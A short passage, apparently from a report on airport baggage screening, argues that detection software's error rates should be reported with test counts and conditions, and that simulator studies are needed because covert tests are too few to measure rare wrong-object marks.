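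Each rate should come with the number of tests it is based on, the types of threat tested, the false alarm rate and the rule about who may clear an alarm. The buyer also needs to know how common threats were in the test and whether screeners had seen the items before. A regulator that considers these figures too sensitive to publish could still require manufacturers to show them to airports in confidence.

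Covert tests alone cannot supply all three rates. If the software marks the wrong object for two to four of every 100 threats, a series of 60 tests would include only one or two such cases. In a simulator, researchers can place as many wrong marks as they need and test professional screeners on them. They can also test a group without the software to estimate omission errors.
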